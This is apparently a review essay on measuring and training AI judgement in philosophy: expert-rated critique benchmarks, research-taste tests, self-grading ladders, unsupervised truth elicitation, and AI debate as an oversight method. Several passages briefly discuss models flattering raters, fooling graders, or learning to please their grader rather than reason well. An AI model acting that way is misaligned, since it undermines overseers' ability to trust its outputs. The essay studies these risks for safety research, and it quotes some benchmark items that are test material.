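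DTBench, the third dataset, covers decision theory in situations like Newcomb's problem, where someone can predict a model's behaviour or the model has to deal with copies of itself. Oesterheld wrote most of the 407 multiple-choice questions, and Cooper checked all the answers. Epoch AI puts the score for random guessing at 40%.

These questions have definite answers. For example, suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, whatever people choose. People who take only the closed box then win $990,000 on average, and people who take both win $11,000. Someone can work this out without deciding which choice is rational. DTBench has another 130 questions about which choices a model favours, but these don't count toward the score because they have no objectively correct answers.

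DTBench is therefore more like a mathematics test than a debate about free will. A model that fails it is probably not ready to reason about such problems, but one that passes may still judge the disputed part poorly.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Cooper and colleagues combine the three scores into the Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI):

CRI = 0.6 × LMCA + 0.2 × ACCoRD + 0.2 × DTBench

On each scale, 0 is what a model would get by guessing at random. A perfect model could get 100 on ACCoRD and about 100 on DTBench. On LMCA it could expect only about 85, because the experts' ratings contain some noise that no judge could predict. The highest score anyone can expect is therefore about

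0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

On August 10, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of slowing. The team updates the scores on a public website.

Most of the remaining room for improvement is in LMCA and ACCoRD, because Claude Fable 5 already answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA scores would start to approach their ceiling in the second half of 2027, and were very uncertain about ACCoRD.

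More capable models seem to judge arguments better, though not always. In the 2025 experiments, newer and larger models usually judged critiques better than older and smaller ones from the same company. One error measure was how often a model put two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, with larger penalties when the experts saw a bigger difference between them. Random guessing scored 0.173, a version of GPT-4 scored 0.152 and GPT-5 scored 0.080. But in August 2026, Anthropic, Google and Meta each had a model that ranked first among the company's models on many outside benchmarks but not on the CRI.

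The steady rise in scores on this index is evidence against the strongest version of Dai's worry, that AI might hardly improve at philosophy while improving quickly in other fields. It doesn't show that AI is improving as fast at philosophy as at mathematics or programming, because a point on this index has no obvious equivalent in those fields.

### What the ratings can miss

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of LMCA's 1,461 critiques, and Oesterheld rated those 16. Judging by the number of ratings, fewer than half of the critiques were rated by a second person. An LMCA score therefore largely measures how well a model agrees with one careful rater.

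Cooper's colleagues agree with her more than models did in 2025. Oesterheld rated 209 of the same critiques in the earlier dataset, and his scores differed from Cooper's first ratings by an average of 0.139, on a measure that combines the seven ratings. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed from her by 0.208 on those critiques. Two other colleagues, who each rated more than 100 critiques, were also closer to her than GPT-5 was.

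In a more careful test, four researchers independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours, under instructions to change a rating only in response to arguments, not because others disagreed. Cooper's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123. After she rechecked most of them, but before any discussion, the difference fell to 0.077, so rechecking alone apparently removed much of her initial error.

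Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One was over a critique of the position that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critic imagined two people who can't walk, one born without legs and one whose government removed their legs at birth. Both live with the same constraint, so the critic found it strange to call only one of them unfree. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, while three colleagues gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. They disagreed about how convincing the example was, and more careful reading couldn't settle that.

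Another dispute was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The critic replied that people have a right to choose where they live. Ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the experts disagreed about whether anyone proposing this would already have taken the objection into account.

Discussion among the raters can remove careless mistakes, but it may leave a bias they all share. The raters belong to a small circle of researchers with similar interests. If they all find a certain kind of thought experiment unconvincing, the dataset will present that opinion as if it were a fact about the arguments. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. Asking philosophers with very different views to rate a few hundred of the critiques would be a good way to test this.

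The experts might also be wrong. If a future model finds a real flaw in a critique that they all rated 1, it will lose marks for giving a lower rating. LMCA can show that a model judges arguments worse than these experts, but it would be hard to use to recognise a model that judges them better. This problem grows as scores approach the ceiling.

Writing style is a more immediate problem. Models wrote half of the critiques in the earlier dataset, and those tended to be weak. Long critiques written by the researchers were nearly always strong. The team hid the source from raters, except in some early ratings, but the raters could often tell when a model had written a critique. A model could therefore score fairly well by recognising the author and ignoring the argument. To make that harder, the team added model-written critiques on which its best AI judges disagreed, and some that those judges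 had wrongly rated highly. Rewriting every critique in the same style and retesting the models would show how much style still helps them.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a more practical kind of judgement by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A research group can waste months on a poor proposal, so this skill would be useful in AI systems that do such research.

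Baig and colleagues took 93 proposals by human researchers, had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that might have led to them, and added some questions of their own. The model then wrote new proposals to answer these questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 of the model's proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four raters, who scored it separately, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

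At first, the researchers hardly agreed. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals for the same question, a researcher from the other pair shared that preference only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgements researchers made after discussion and with strong confidence. The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and it limits how often any one proposal can appear. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the official answer on 77% of these pairs.

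The models did much worse. Their scores ranged from about 41% to 60%, where random guessing would get 50%. Fable 5 scored highest. Every other model, including Opus 5, the leader on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, scored close enough to 50% that it could have been guessing.

With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Fable 5 is therefore only just distinguishable from guessing, and a model that scores 42% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. The test provides little evidence about which model is best, but strong evidence that most of them do much worse than the researchers.

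### Why the results look so different

A score of 60% correct doesn't mean the same thing as an LMCA score of 60. A rough conversion is possible if ratings follow a bell curve. A judge whose ratings have a correlation of *r* with the experts' ratings will then put two randomly chosen critiques in the right order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

where the arcsine is in radians. Even if Opus 5 had full marks on ACCoRD and DTBench, it would have needed an LMCA score of about 56 to reach its total of 73.6. That corresponds to ordering 69% of pairs correctly. The LMCA ceiling of 85 corresponds to 82%, not far from the estimate of 77% for humans on TASTE. Real ratings don't follow a bell curve very closely, but the difference in scales probably can't explain why Opus 5 did well on one test and poorly on the other.

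One likely reason is that LMCA gives the judge most of the information needed. Someone can find the mistake in the weak critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument by reading a few sentences closely, whereas choosing between research proposals requires predicting which project would work and deciding how much its results would matter. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and classified the causes of their disagreements. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and in 21% they gave different weights to importance, novelty and ease. Only 17% came from misreading the proposal.

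The way Baig and colleagues produced the proposals may also have made the test harder for models. Opus 4.6 both wrote and graded the drafts, and the process discarded those with lower grades. This probably removed many of the faults that a model could recognise and left those that models tend to miss, before the researchers saw any proposals. LMCA, by contrast, includes both terrible critiques and excellent ones.

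Models also made some avoidable mistakes. A model's stated probability that one proposal was better could shift by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the two proposals changed. Researchers and models received the same scoring instructions, which said not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but models often did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models' accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

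Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs that did not share a question. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same set-up, it was right about only four of the 18 pairs that did. This is worse than guessing and suggests that the model consistently applied the wrong standard. Developers may be able to correct this with better instructions, which would be much easier than teaching a model to predict the results of research.

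One reader of the *TASTE* announcement thought that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to show what they could do. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and apparently couldn't search the web. Another reader asked about letting models debate the proposals with each other. The researchers agreed more after discussion, so it would be reasonable to let models do the same.

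Models do much better when they can learn from experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight difficult AI research problems. The tested model designed an experiment, a separate coding model ran it and reported the results, and the tested model used them to plan the next experiment. Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt at each problem from a group of 24 human experts. To reach the same score, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power for its experiments as the best human attempts did, although the uncertainty was large.

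Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that Baig and colleagues tested, and designing experiments is a different task from choosing between proposals. But the contrast fits the pattern that models are strongest where they can try something and measure the result. Judgments on TASTE could eventually be checked against measured results too, if somebody carried out both projects in each pair and compared the results.

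### Whether extra reasoning helps

Writing out a long chain of reasoning before answering greatly improves many models' results in mathematics and programming, but in 2025 it made little difference to how well they judged critiques. Cooper and colleagues compared versions with and without this kind of reasoning in ten pairs of identical or closely related models. The reasoning version did better in six pairs, worse in three, and tied in one, but none of the differences was larger than the margin of error.

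The index published in August 2026 can't show whether this has changed, because the team ran every model at its maximum effort. TASTE gives some newer evidence. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score each proposal separately. No other model that Baig and colleagues tested improved with extra reasoning in both versions of the task. The 2025 finding may still hold for most models, but Fable 5's results suggest that it isn't a permanent limit.

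Cooper and colleagues' best guess about the 2025 result was that developers mostly train this kind of reasoning on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. If so, developers may have to train models on conceptual questions directly, and expert ratings like those in LMCA are one possible source of reward.

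## Training philosophical skill without an answer key

Training needs many ratings, and experts produce them slowly. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports small training experiments that each scored about 60,000 answers. At five minutes per answer, experts would need about 5,000 hours to rate that many. Experts might also fail to recognise work much better than their own, so their ratings could stop helping once a model reached their level.

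Some researchers want to get more use out of expert judgement by collecting it in a more useful form, imitating it, or having models gradually take over the grading. Others want to find the habits of reasoning that work best on checkable questions and rely on them for conceptual questions.

### Collecting and imitating good judgement

In *Should we just be building more datasets?* (2024), Gabriel Recchia argues that developers should collect examples of the skills that help people avoid large mistakes. One is noticing when an argument misleads without containing a false statement, perhaps by leaving out the facts on the other side. Another is spotting a plan's side effects. For example, a business plan to buy a certain amount of a rare mineral may sound reasonable until someone realises that the amount is nearly the whole world's supply and that some cancer treatments depend on the mineral.

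Recchia gives the most detail about errors that build up over a long argument, where each step looks fine but the conclusion is absurd. Developers would start with arguments they know to be correct and ask a model to insert subtle errors that lead to false conclusions. They would keep the altered arguments that fool the same model, then look for ways to tell that an argument has gone wrong even without finding the faulty step. For example, someone who has solved an equation for *x* can substitute the answer back in, and if the two sides differ, there is a mistake somewhere. Developers would train the model on examples of such checks, including sound arguments that pass, so that it doesn't learn to see errors everywhere.

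Philosophers have a rough equivalent, which is to apply an argument's premises to a different case and see whether the result is unacceptable. But they often disagree about what is unacceptable. Some would accept that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a small, very happy one, because they find the argument's premises more convincing than the intuition against its conclusion. A developer who labelled that argument faulty would be taking a side.

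Recchia didn't know whether skill at finding errors carries over from one field to another. Only two of the datasets he listed marked errors in the steps from premises to conclusions, and they covered only mathematics and logic. He thought a model might become very good at finding errors in those fields but remain poor at finding them in philosophy or economics, and that people should test whether this happens before trusting models to criticise their own work.

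AI Impacts awarded the essay $3,000 in its contest and published comments by Linh Chi Nguyen, who wrote that Recchia hadn't analysed whether more training data would improve wisdom. She also thought the proposal left most of the hard decisions about the data's contents to whoever carried it out. Nguyen later helped to build LMCA, the collection of expert-rated critiques, which involved making many of those decisions for one skill.

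In *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, Leong proposes that models learn to imitate particular people instead of learning separate skills. Developers would first train a model on general text, then on serious discussions, and finally on the writings and conversations of people they consider wise, making a separate version for each person. Someone with a difficult decision could consult several of these imitations and have them discuss it.

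Imitating a particular person is attractive because "would this person say that?" is much easier to check than "is that wise?" Developers can ask the person or, if the person is dead, hold back some of their writings from training and see how well the model predicts them. Leong also thinks that an imitation does less harm when it fools its graders, because they are misled about what one person would say, not about what is true. He expects users to be more sceptical too, since they can see that the imitations disagree.

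He contrasts this with rating a model's answers directly for wisdom. People disagree about what wisdom is, and it can take years to learn whether advice was good. The phrasing of a question also tends to reveal the answer the person wants, so a model can easily earn high ratings through flattery. A more restricted system that could only choose from a fixed stock of wise sayings would have fewer opportunities to manipulate people, but it would give them little help in applying the sayings.

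Imitation still requires a disputed judgement, but at an earlier stage, when somebody decides who is wise. Leong accepts this and thinks it is better to choose openly than to hide the choice in an average of many raters' opinions. Accurate imitations would also repeat the mistakes of the people they imitate. Leong hopes that the imitations could do better than those people by getting more information and arguing with one another, and that people could even become wiser by talking to them and then provide better training data. He calls his assessments "hot-takes", and Nguyen was not convinced that imitation was the best of the approaches.

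### A ladder of graders

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, has proposed a way for AI systems to become better philosophers than the people who first train them. Philosophers would design tests and grade a model's work, and developers would modify the model to get higher grades. Adelstein thinks current models are worse at philosophy than PhD students in the field but better than most undergraduates. He expects this first stage to produce a model somewhat better than most human philosophers. That model would grade its successor, which would grade the next one, and so on.

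As with LMCA, the graders would score the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agreed with the conclusion. A clearly false conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat, would still lower the score, since it presumably results from bad reasoning.

The plan depends on graders being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Adelstein points out that it is easier to recognise the work of Derek Parfit, the influential moral philosopher, as very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level. But Parfit's readers have decades of other philosophers' responses to guide them. Someone grading a new model's philosophy would not have that help.

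Let *s* be a grader's own skill and *R*(*s*) the highest level of skill that the grader can assess reliably. The ladder goes up only while

*R*(*s*) > *s*

Suppose a grader with a skill of 50 can assess work up to 60, one at 60 can assess work up to 65, and one at 65 can assess work only up to 65. Progress then stops at 65. Adelstein accepts that the gap between a grader's skill and the work it can assess might close at some point, though he would be a bit surprised if the pattern stopped abruptly. In this example the gap shrinks gradually, from 10 to 5 to 0, and progress still stops. Developers might not notice, because the top model would keep giving grades and its successors could keep earning higher ones.

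Each round also has to make the next model better at philosophy, and not just better at producing what its grader likes. Suppose each round has a 95% chance of pointing the right way, whatever happened in the others. The chance that ten rounds all do so is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If each round has a 99% chance of going well, the chance that all ten do is about 90%. Raising that to 95% requires about 99.5% per round. These numbers are only illustrative, and a later round might repair an earlier mistake. But the ladder makes such repairs difficult, because a model that has learned to rate a certain kind of bad argument highly will grade its successor. The risk may also grow over time, since human philosophers can check the early rounds much better than the late ones.

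Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought's podcast, doubts that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as the plan needs it to.

### An experiment with self-grading

Researchers can test self-grading on problems with known answers by hiding the answers from the model. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using logic puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out which from what they say about each other.

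A model wrote several solutions to each puzzle, then judged each one many times. The researchers kept the solutions that the model judged fairly consistently to be right or wrong, and trained it to prefer the ones it had judged right. They could then run another round with the improved model. The training puzzles involved two or three people, and the test puzzles involved up to eight. The table gives results for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, using the best settings reported for each number of rounds.

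| Training | Correct on all puzzles | Correct on puzzles with 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| One round of self-grading | 40.7% | 17.5% |
| Two rounds of self-grading | 43.3% | 20.3% |
| Three rounds of self-grading | 44.1% | 19.7% |
| One round of self-grading, then one with the real answers | 53.2% | 30.2% |

Self-grading improved accuracy, but the gains fell from 9.7 percentage points to 2.6 and then 0.8 over three rounds. When the researchers required more consistent judgements in the third round, accuracy fell to 40.4%. One round with the real answers then helped far more than further self-grading did, so the model could still have learned from these puzzles after its own grades stopped helping.

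In a version where the model received feedback and revised its solutions, the larger Gemma 3 12B reached 52.8%, almost the same as the 53.6% it reached with real answers. The smallest model gained less than one point from a round of self-grading. This gives Adelstein's plan some support, because it suggests that self-grading can work well if the grader is already good enough.

But these puzzles suit self-grading unusually well, because a model can check a solution by seeing whether each statement fits, which is much easier than finding the solution. The gap in difficulty between recognising good work and producing it is probably smaller in philosophy. Qi and colleagues also knew that the small model had stalled because they had the correct answers, which nobody would have for a ladder of philosophers.

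### Whether agreement between models is evidence

Adelstein suggests training several models separately and comparing their conclusions. If the models were all finding the truth, their conclusions should converge. People could then trust them on the subjects where they agreed and stay cautious about the rest.

Agreement is strong evidence only if the models would make different mistakes. Suppose three models each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.7³, or 34.3%, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If they agree, the probability that they are right is therefore

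0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 93%

Now suppose that half the time all three repeat an opinion that is common in their training data, which is also right 70% of the time. They will agree much more often, but the probability that they are right when they agree falls to about 76%, only slightly better than the 70% from asking one of them.

Leading models probably resemble the second case more than the first, because their developers train them on much of the same text. Different companies might also hire similar philosophers as graders. If those philosophers share a preference, a ladder could make every later model's answers agree with it.

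*Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* also recommends training several agents to form a kind of parliament of advisers. Graders would score the agents on, for example, how they respond to evidence and whether they identify important uncertainties. To stop graders from rewarding agreement with their own views, developers would choose questions on which graders have no preconceptions, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrolment, rather than whether guns should be legal.

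That is sensible advice for training general habits of reasoning, but most people already have opinions about ethics. The essay proposes training the agents under only slightly different conditions, which might leave them with the same errors. Varying the likely sources of bias, for instance by using philosophers from different traditions as graders, would be more informative. Comparing the results of entirely different training methods, as Adelstein suggests, would be better still.

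Disagreement is useful too, because when two models give incompatible answers, at least one must be wrong. But the models might keep disagreeing however skilled they become. Adelstein considers the possibility that an ideal Kantian philosopher would be neither better nor worse than an ideal utilitarian. He hopes that enough philosophical skill would let someone see which moral theories are true, just as enough knowledge of biology lets someone see that evolution is true. However, moral philosophers have no evidence similar to the fossils and later DNA that settled biologists' arguments, so the comparison doesn't tell us much about whether the models would converge.

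### Shulman's plan

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a way to choose between styles of reasoning without asking anyone to grade philosophy. Adelstein, who describes the plan, thinks it is arguably the most promising one. Developers would train several superintelligent systems on different epistemic constitutions, which are sets of rules for forming beliefs. The constitutions might differ in how much weight they give to intuition, how they trade off simplicity against fit with the data, or whether they give more weight to intuitions about particular cases than to intuitions about general principles.

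The developers would then test all the systems on checkable questions in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. Finally, they would put the conceptual questions to the system whose constitution had done best, and trust its answers.

The plan first requires a way to give a model a lasting set of rules. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, show that something like this is possible. They wrote constitutions describing an agent that is cautious with money and other resources but still accepts good bets. One copy of the model had the constitution in its prompt and acted as a teacher. Another copy, which didn't see the constitution, was trained to respond as the teacher would. The trained models became more cautious even on kinds of tests that weren't used in training, though Google's Gemma models usually adopted the new character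 more readily than Alibaba's Qwen models.

Training on a constitution about risk also shifted the models' views on other matters. All four became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, and they moved somewhat away from evidential decision theory, the view that favours taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Their overall scores for conceptual reasoning hardly changed. In Shulman's plan, shifts like these could make it hard to tell whether a model's moral views came from its epistemic rules or from an accident of training.

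Even if the training worked perfectly, the tests might not pick out a single constitution. Suppose that constitution A has a model give up a general principle whenever it conflicts with a clear judgement about a particular case. Constitution B has a model keep a simple principle that has worked well elsewhere and distrust its reactions to strange cases. Each model forecasts 1,000 events, and the developers calculate its average error as

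(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability that the model gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% gets 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Both models average 0.15. They have seen the results of so many past forecasts that each has learned when to rely on a simple rule and when to make an exception.

The developers now ask both models whether a surgeon may kill one healthy person to save five patients who need organ transplants. Model A answers no, because it treats this judgement as clearer than any moral principle. Model B answers yes, because the principle that it is better to save more lives has worked well in many other cases, and its constitution makes it discount the feeling that this case is different. If the developers thought A and B equally likely to be right about ethics before the forecasting test,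 the tie on that test gives them no reason to change their minds.

A clear winner would help only if the reason it won also applied to ethics. If B had scored 0.14 because simple statistical rules beat hunches about elections, that wouldn't show that simple principles beat strong intuitions about killing. A constitution could also contain a rule that applies only to moral questions, which no number of forecasts would test. Developers could require every rule to apply to all subjects, but that would assume good reasoning is the same in every subject, which they need to show for the plan to work.

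Adelstein recognises much of this problem. He accepts that reasoning well about checkable questions might mostly require finding simple theories that fit the data, while being right about ethics might depend on starting with the right intuitions. He replies that the training might also improve intuitions. For example, people often fail to care about the size of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and a superintelligent system presumably wouldn't make that mistake. He also suggests combining the answers of several systems with the best constitutions, so that the result depends less on the quirks of any one system. In the transplant case, however, combining A and B would only produce uncertainty.

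### Whether methods that suit science suit philosophy

In a discussion with Dai about AI and human judgement, Shulman argued that AI could greatly expand the processes that let science and prediction markets correct their errors. AI systems could, with little effort, check their answers for consistency, cross-examine one another and make forecasts on a huge range of questions, including philosophical ones. He expected this to bring people's beliefs much closer together. Dai doubted that the same AI techniques would work equally well for science and philosophy, and he wanted to see the idea worked out in detail before relying on it.

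Some of these processes apply to philosophy. A consistency test can catch a model giving incompatible answers about insect consciousness, and cross-examination can expose a bad argument. Forecasts are less useful, because no future event will show whether free will exists. The processes that apply best are therefore mainly those that remove contradictions, but two consistent systems can still disagree about the surgeon.

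Another participant asked Dai whether people who are good at science are really so different from people who are good at philosophy. Dai, who is known for his work in both cryptography and philosophy, answered that many cryptographers are far better than he is at technical work, and that anyone who lasts in the field has to be intelligent and careful. Yet most of them don't seem to him to be particularly good philosophers. He guessed that philosophy also requires good philosophical intuitions, but he had little idea what those consist of.

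This is one person's impression, and most cryptographers have probably spent little time on philosophy. The evidence would be stronger if people who had studied both subjects for years were still usually good at only one. But if Dai is right about intuitions, a search for the best forecaster or mathematician could easily select a system that lacks them.

### What carries over in experiments

Experiments on language models give some idea of how far training on checkable questions improves performance on other tasks. Yin and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. They trained some copies on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers, and others on open-ended requests, using a reward model to score the responses. They then tested all the copies on both kinds of task. Another language model judged the open-ended responses by comparing them with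 those of a reference model.

On one benchmark, training on mathematics raised the model's win rate in open-ended comparisons from 4.3% to 29.9%, while training on open-ended requests raised it to 61.2%. Training on checkable questions from a wider range of subjects raised it to only 35.1%, and a model that an earlier team had trained on 46 times as many such questions won 30.3%. Some skill carried over, but adding more checkable questions didn't close the gap with training on open-ended requests.

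The transfer in the other direction was stronger. The copy trained on open-ended requests scored 79.2% on a standard mathematics test, almost the same as the 79.8% for the copy trained on mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may already have learned something about correct reasoning from people's preferences. If a reward model can also learn this from expert ratings of arguments, training with it might improve a model's reasoning more widely.

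This study measured the quality of ordinary chat responses, which are very different from philosophy. Part of the gap may also reflect the judge's scoring preferences, because a model trained to score well with a reward model has an advantage with any judge that gives high scores to similar responses. The gap remained on a second benchmark after the researchers adjusted for length and formatting (77.0% against 62.8%), but a judge can have other biases.

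*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) examines ways to get true answers from a model when people can't supply them. One approach trains a simple detector on the model's internal activity while the model processes easy labelled statements, such as which of two numbers is larger. Researchers hope the detector learns to recognise truth in general and will therefore work on harder statements. Other approaches use no labels and look for patterns in the model's own judgements, such as opposite verdicts on a statement and its denial.

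These techniques often found something other than truth. In one test, researchers used them to identify which statements from a fact-checking website were factually correct. Most instead sorted the statements by political leaning, which was apparently a more prominent feature for the model. Combining several detectors helped in some cases but didn't reliably solve the problem, which is another reason to be careful about trusting agreement between models.

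Another test mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about how things ought to be. A good technique would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and middling scores to the political claims. None of the techniques did this reliably. This suggests that it is risky to test a system on checkable questions and then trust it on conceptual ones, because it may sound just as confident about ethics as about arithmetic. However, the models were fairly old and answered without writing out their reasoning.

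None of these experiments trained a model on checkable questions and then had experts assess its philosophy, but the materials to do so now exist. Researchers could train one copy of a model on mathematics and another on some of LMCA's expert ratings, then compare how well the two judge critiques of positions neither has seen. To address Recchia's question more directly, they could train a third copy to find errors in mathematical proofs. If that copy improved as much at judging critiques as the one trained on expert ratings, developers would have much less need for philosophers as graders.

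## Debate between AI systems on ethical questions

Unless questions with checkable answers turn out to be enough, someone will have to judge models' philosophical work, and the models may eventually be better at philosophy than the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed helping the judge by having two equally capable AI systems argue about a question. A person or a weaker model then decides which system wins.

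### How a debate works

Both debaters see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, and developers train both to win. After training, users only need the opening answer, because the debaters should have learned to open with answers they can defend.

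Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which the judge prefers. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and Alice has no answer, so Bob wins. The judge hadn't thought about passports and never had to compare every destination. If both debaters are good at choosing their strongest points, one line of argument is evidence about how the others would have gone.

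Debate is most powerful when the debaters can keep narrowing their disagreement. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below one million, and Bob says she is wrong. Alice gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. They then split that half the same way. After about 20 such steps they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any question in a large class called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

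For debate to work with real debaters and judges, lying must be harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues ran a small test with images of handwritten digits. A judge model that saw six random pixels identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest and a dishonest debater chose the pixels, it sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. The researchers accepted that someone could believe such results and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions, because people may be hard to argue out of mistaken moral views.

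In a related method, iterated amplification, a person who can't answer a hard question breaks it into easier ones, has a model answer those, and combines the answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, and the person uses the improved model on the parts of harder questions. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes described this as training a model to imitate copies of you doing small tasks, then training another to imitate you working with a team of those copies, and so on.

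To find out whether insects suffer, someone might ask whether they have nerves that detect damage, whether they protect their injuries, and how much either fact shows about what they feel. The last question is about as hard as the original one. In a debate, the person doesn't have to think of the right smaller questions, because each debater looks for the weak point in the other's case.

### A debate about a willing servant

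Suppose a company plans to create a digital mind that wants only to do its users' accounts. Alice argues that this would be wrong, and Bob argues that it would be permissible.

Alice says the mind would be miserable. Bob answers that an early version of it says it enjoys the work, and Alice replies that the company trained it to say so. The judge can check the training records, and if Alice is right, the mind's statements about its feelings are poor evidence. But that doesn't show that it is unhappy, and nobody knows how to measure whether it feels anything. Bob suggests assuming, for the sake of argument, that it would be happy.

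Alice now says the digital mind's wants would not be its own, because somebody else caused them. Bob points out that genes and parents cause people's wants too, so by Alice's principle nobody's wants are their own. The judge can see that this follows without having a view about digital minds, so Alice has to change her principle. She says instead that the problem is that the company chose the wants for its own benefit.

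Bob describes a couple who have a daughter because they need help on their farm, and raise her to love farming. Alice says the daughter could still leave, but the digital mind could never want to do anything else. Engineers could test her claim about the digital mind by telling the early version about other kinds of work and seeing whether its wants change.

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, are debating an ethical question before a judge. Alice asks the judge to imagine that scientists alter a human embryo so that the person will love being a servant and never want another life. Most people would find this horrifying. Bob says that the horror comes from thinking of real slaves, who hated what their owners forced them to do, and that it doesn't apply to someone who is happy. Alice answers that it is degrading to design a person for someone else's convenience, even if that person is content.

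By now neither debater is relying on a factual error or a contradiction. The judge has to decide, with little besides intuition to rely on, whether the servant's contentment is enough to make creating it permissible. The holiday debate also depended on the judge's preferences in the end, but those preferences help determine which holiday is best for the judge. Liking Bob's conclusion doesn't make it true, unless morality depends on what the judge would accept, which philosophers also dispute.

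The debate has still been useful, because it ruled out a bad piece of evidence and an overly broad principle and showed what the answer depends on. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. Here, the best answer might be that the plan is permissible if contentment is enough and wrong otherwise.

### Debates with an answer key

Researchers have mostly tested debate on questions with known answers, so they can count how often judges are right. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against a claim using relevant sources, and the judge could question them. In other sessions, a single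 copy acted as an adviser and argued for a randomly chosen answer.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used debates about little-known developments in science and technology, on questions with known answers. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. The 507 participants were divided among five experiments, and about half began with a false general belief about their topic.

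| Study | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate helped mainstream judges most. They were right 71.1% of the time after a debate and 55.9% after hearing a single adviser. For sceptical judges the figures were 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. When judges started with the right answer and a single adviser argued against it, only about half kept it.

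The gain in the 2026 study looks larger, but the judges in the debate group started below 50%, so guessing alone would have raised their score. They finished at 57.6%, not far above chance. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers combined the votes of each group's members and gave more weight to confident judges. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

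Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss the debates, after instructing some to start from true beliefs and others from false ones. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. A panel of identical judges may therefore be a poor safeguard against error.

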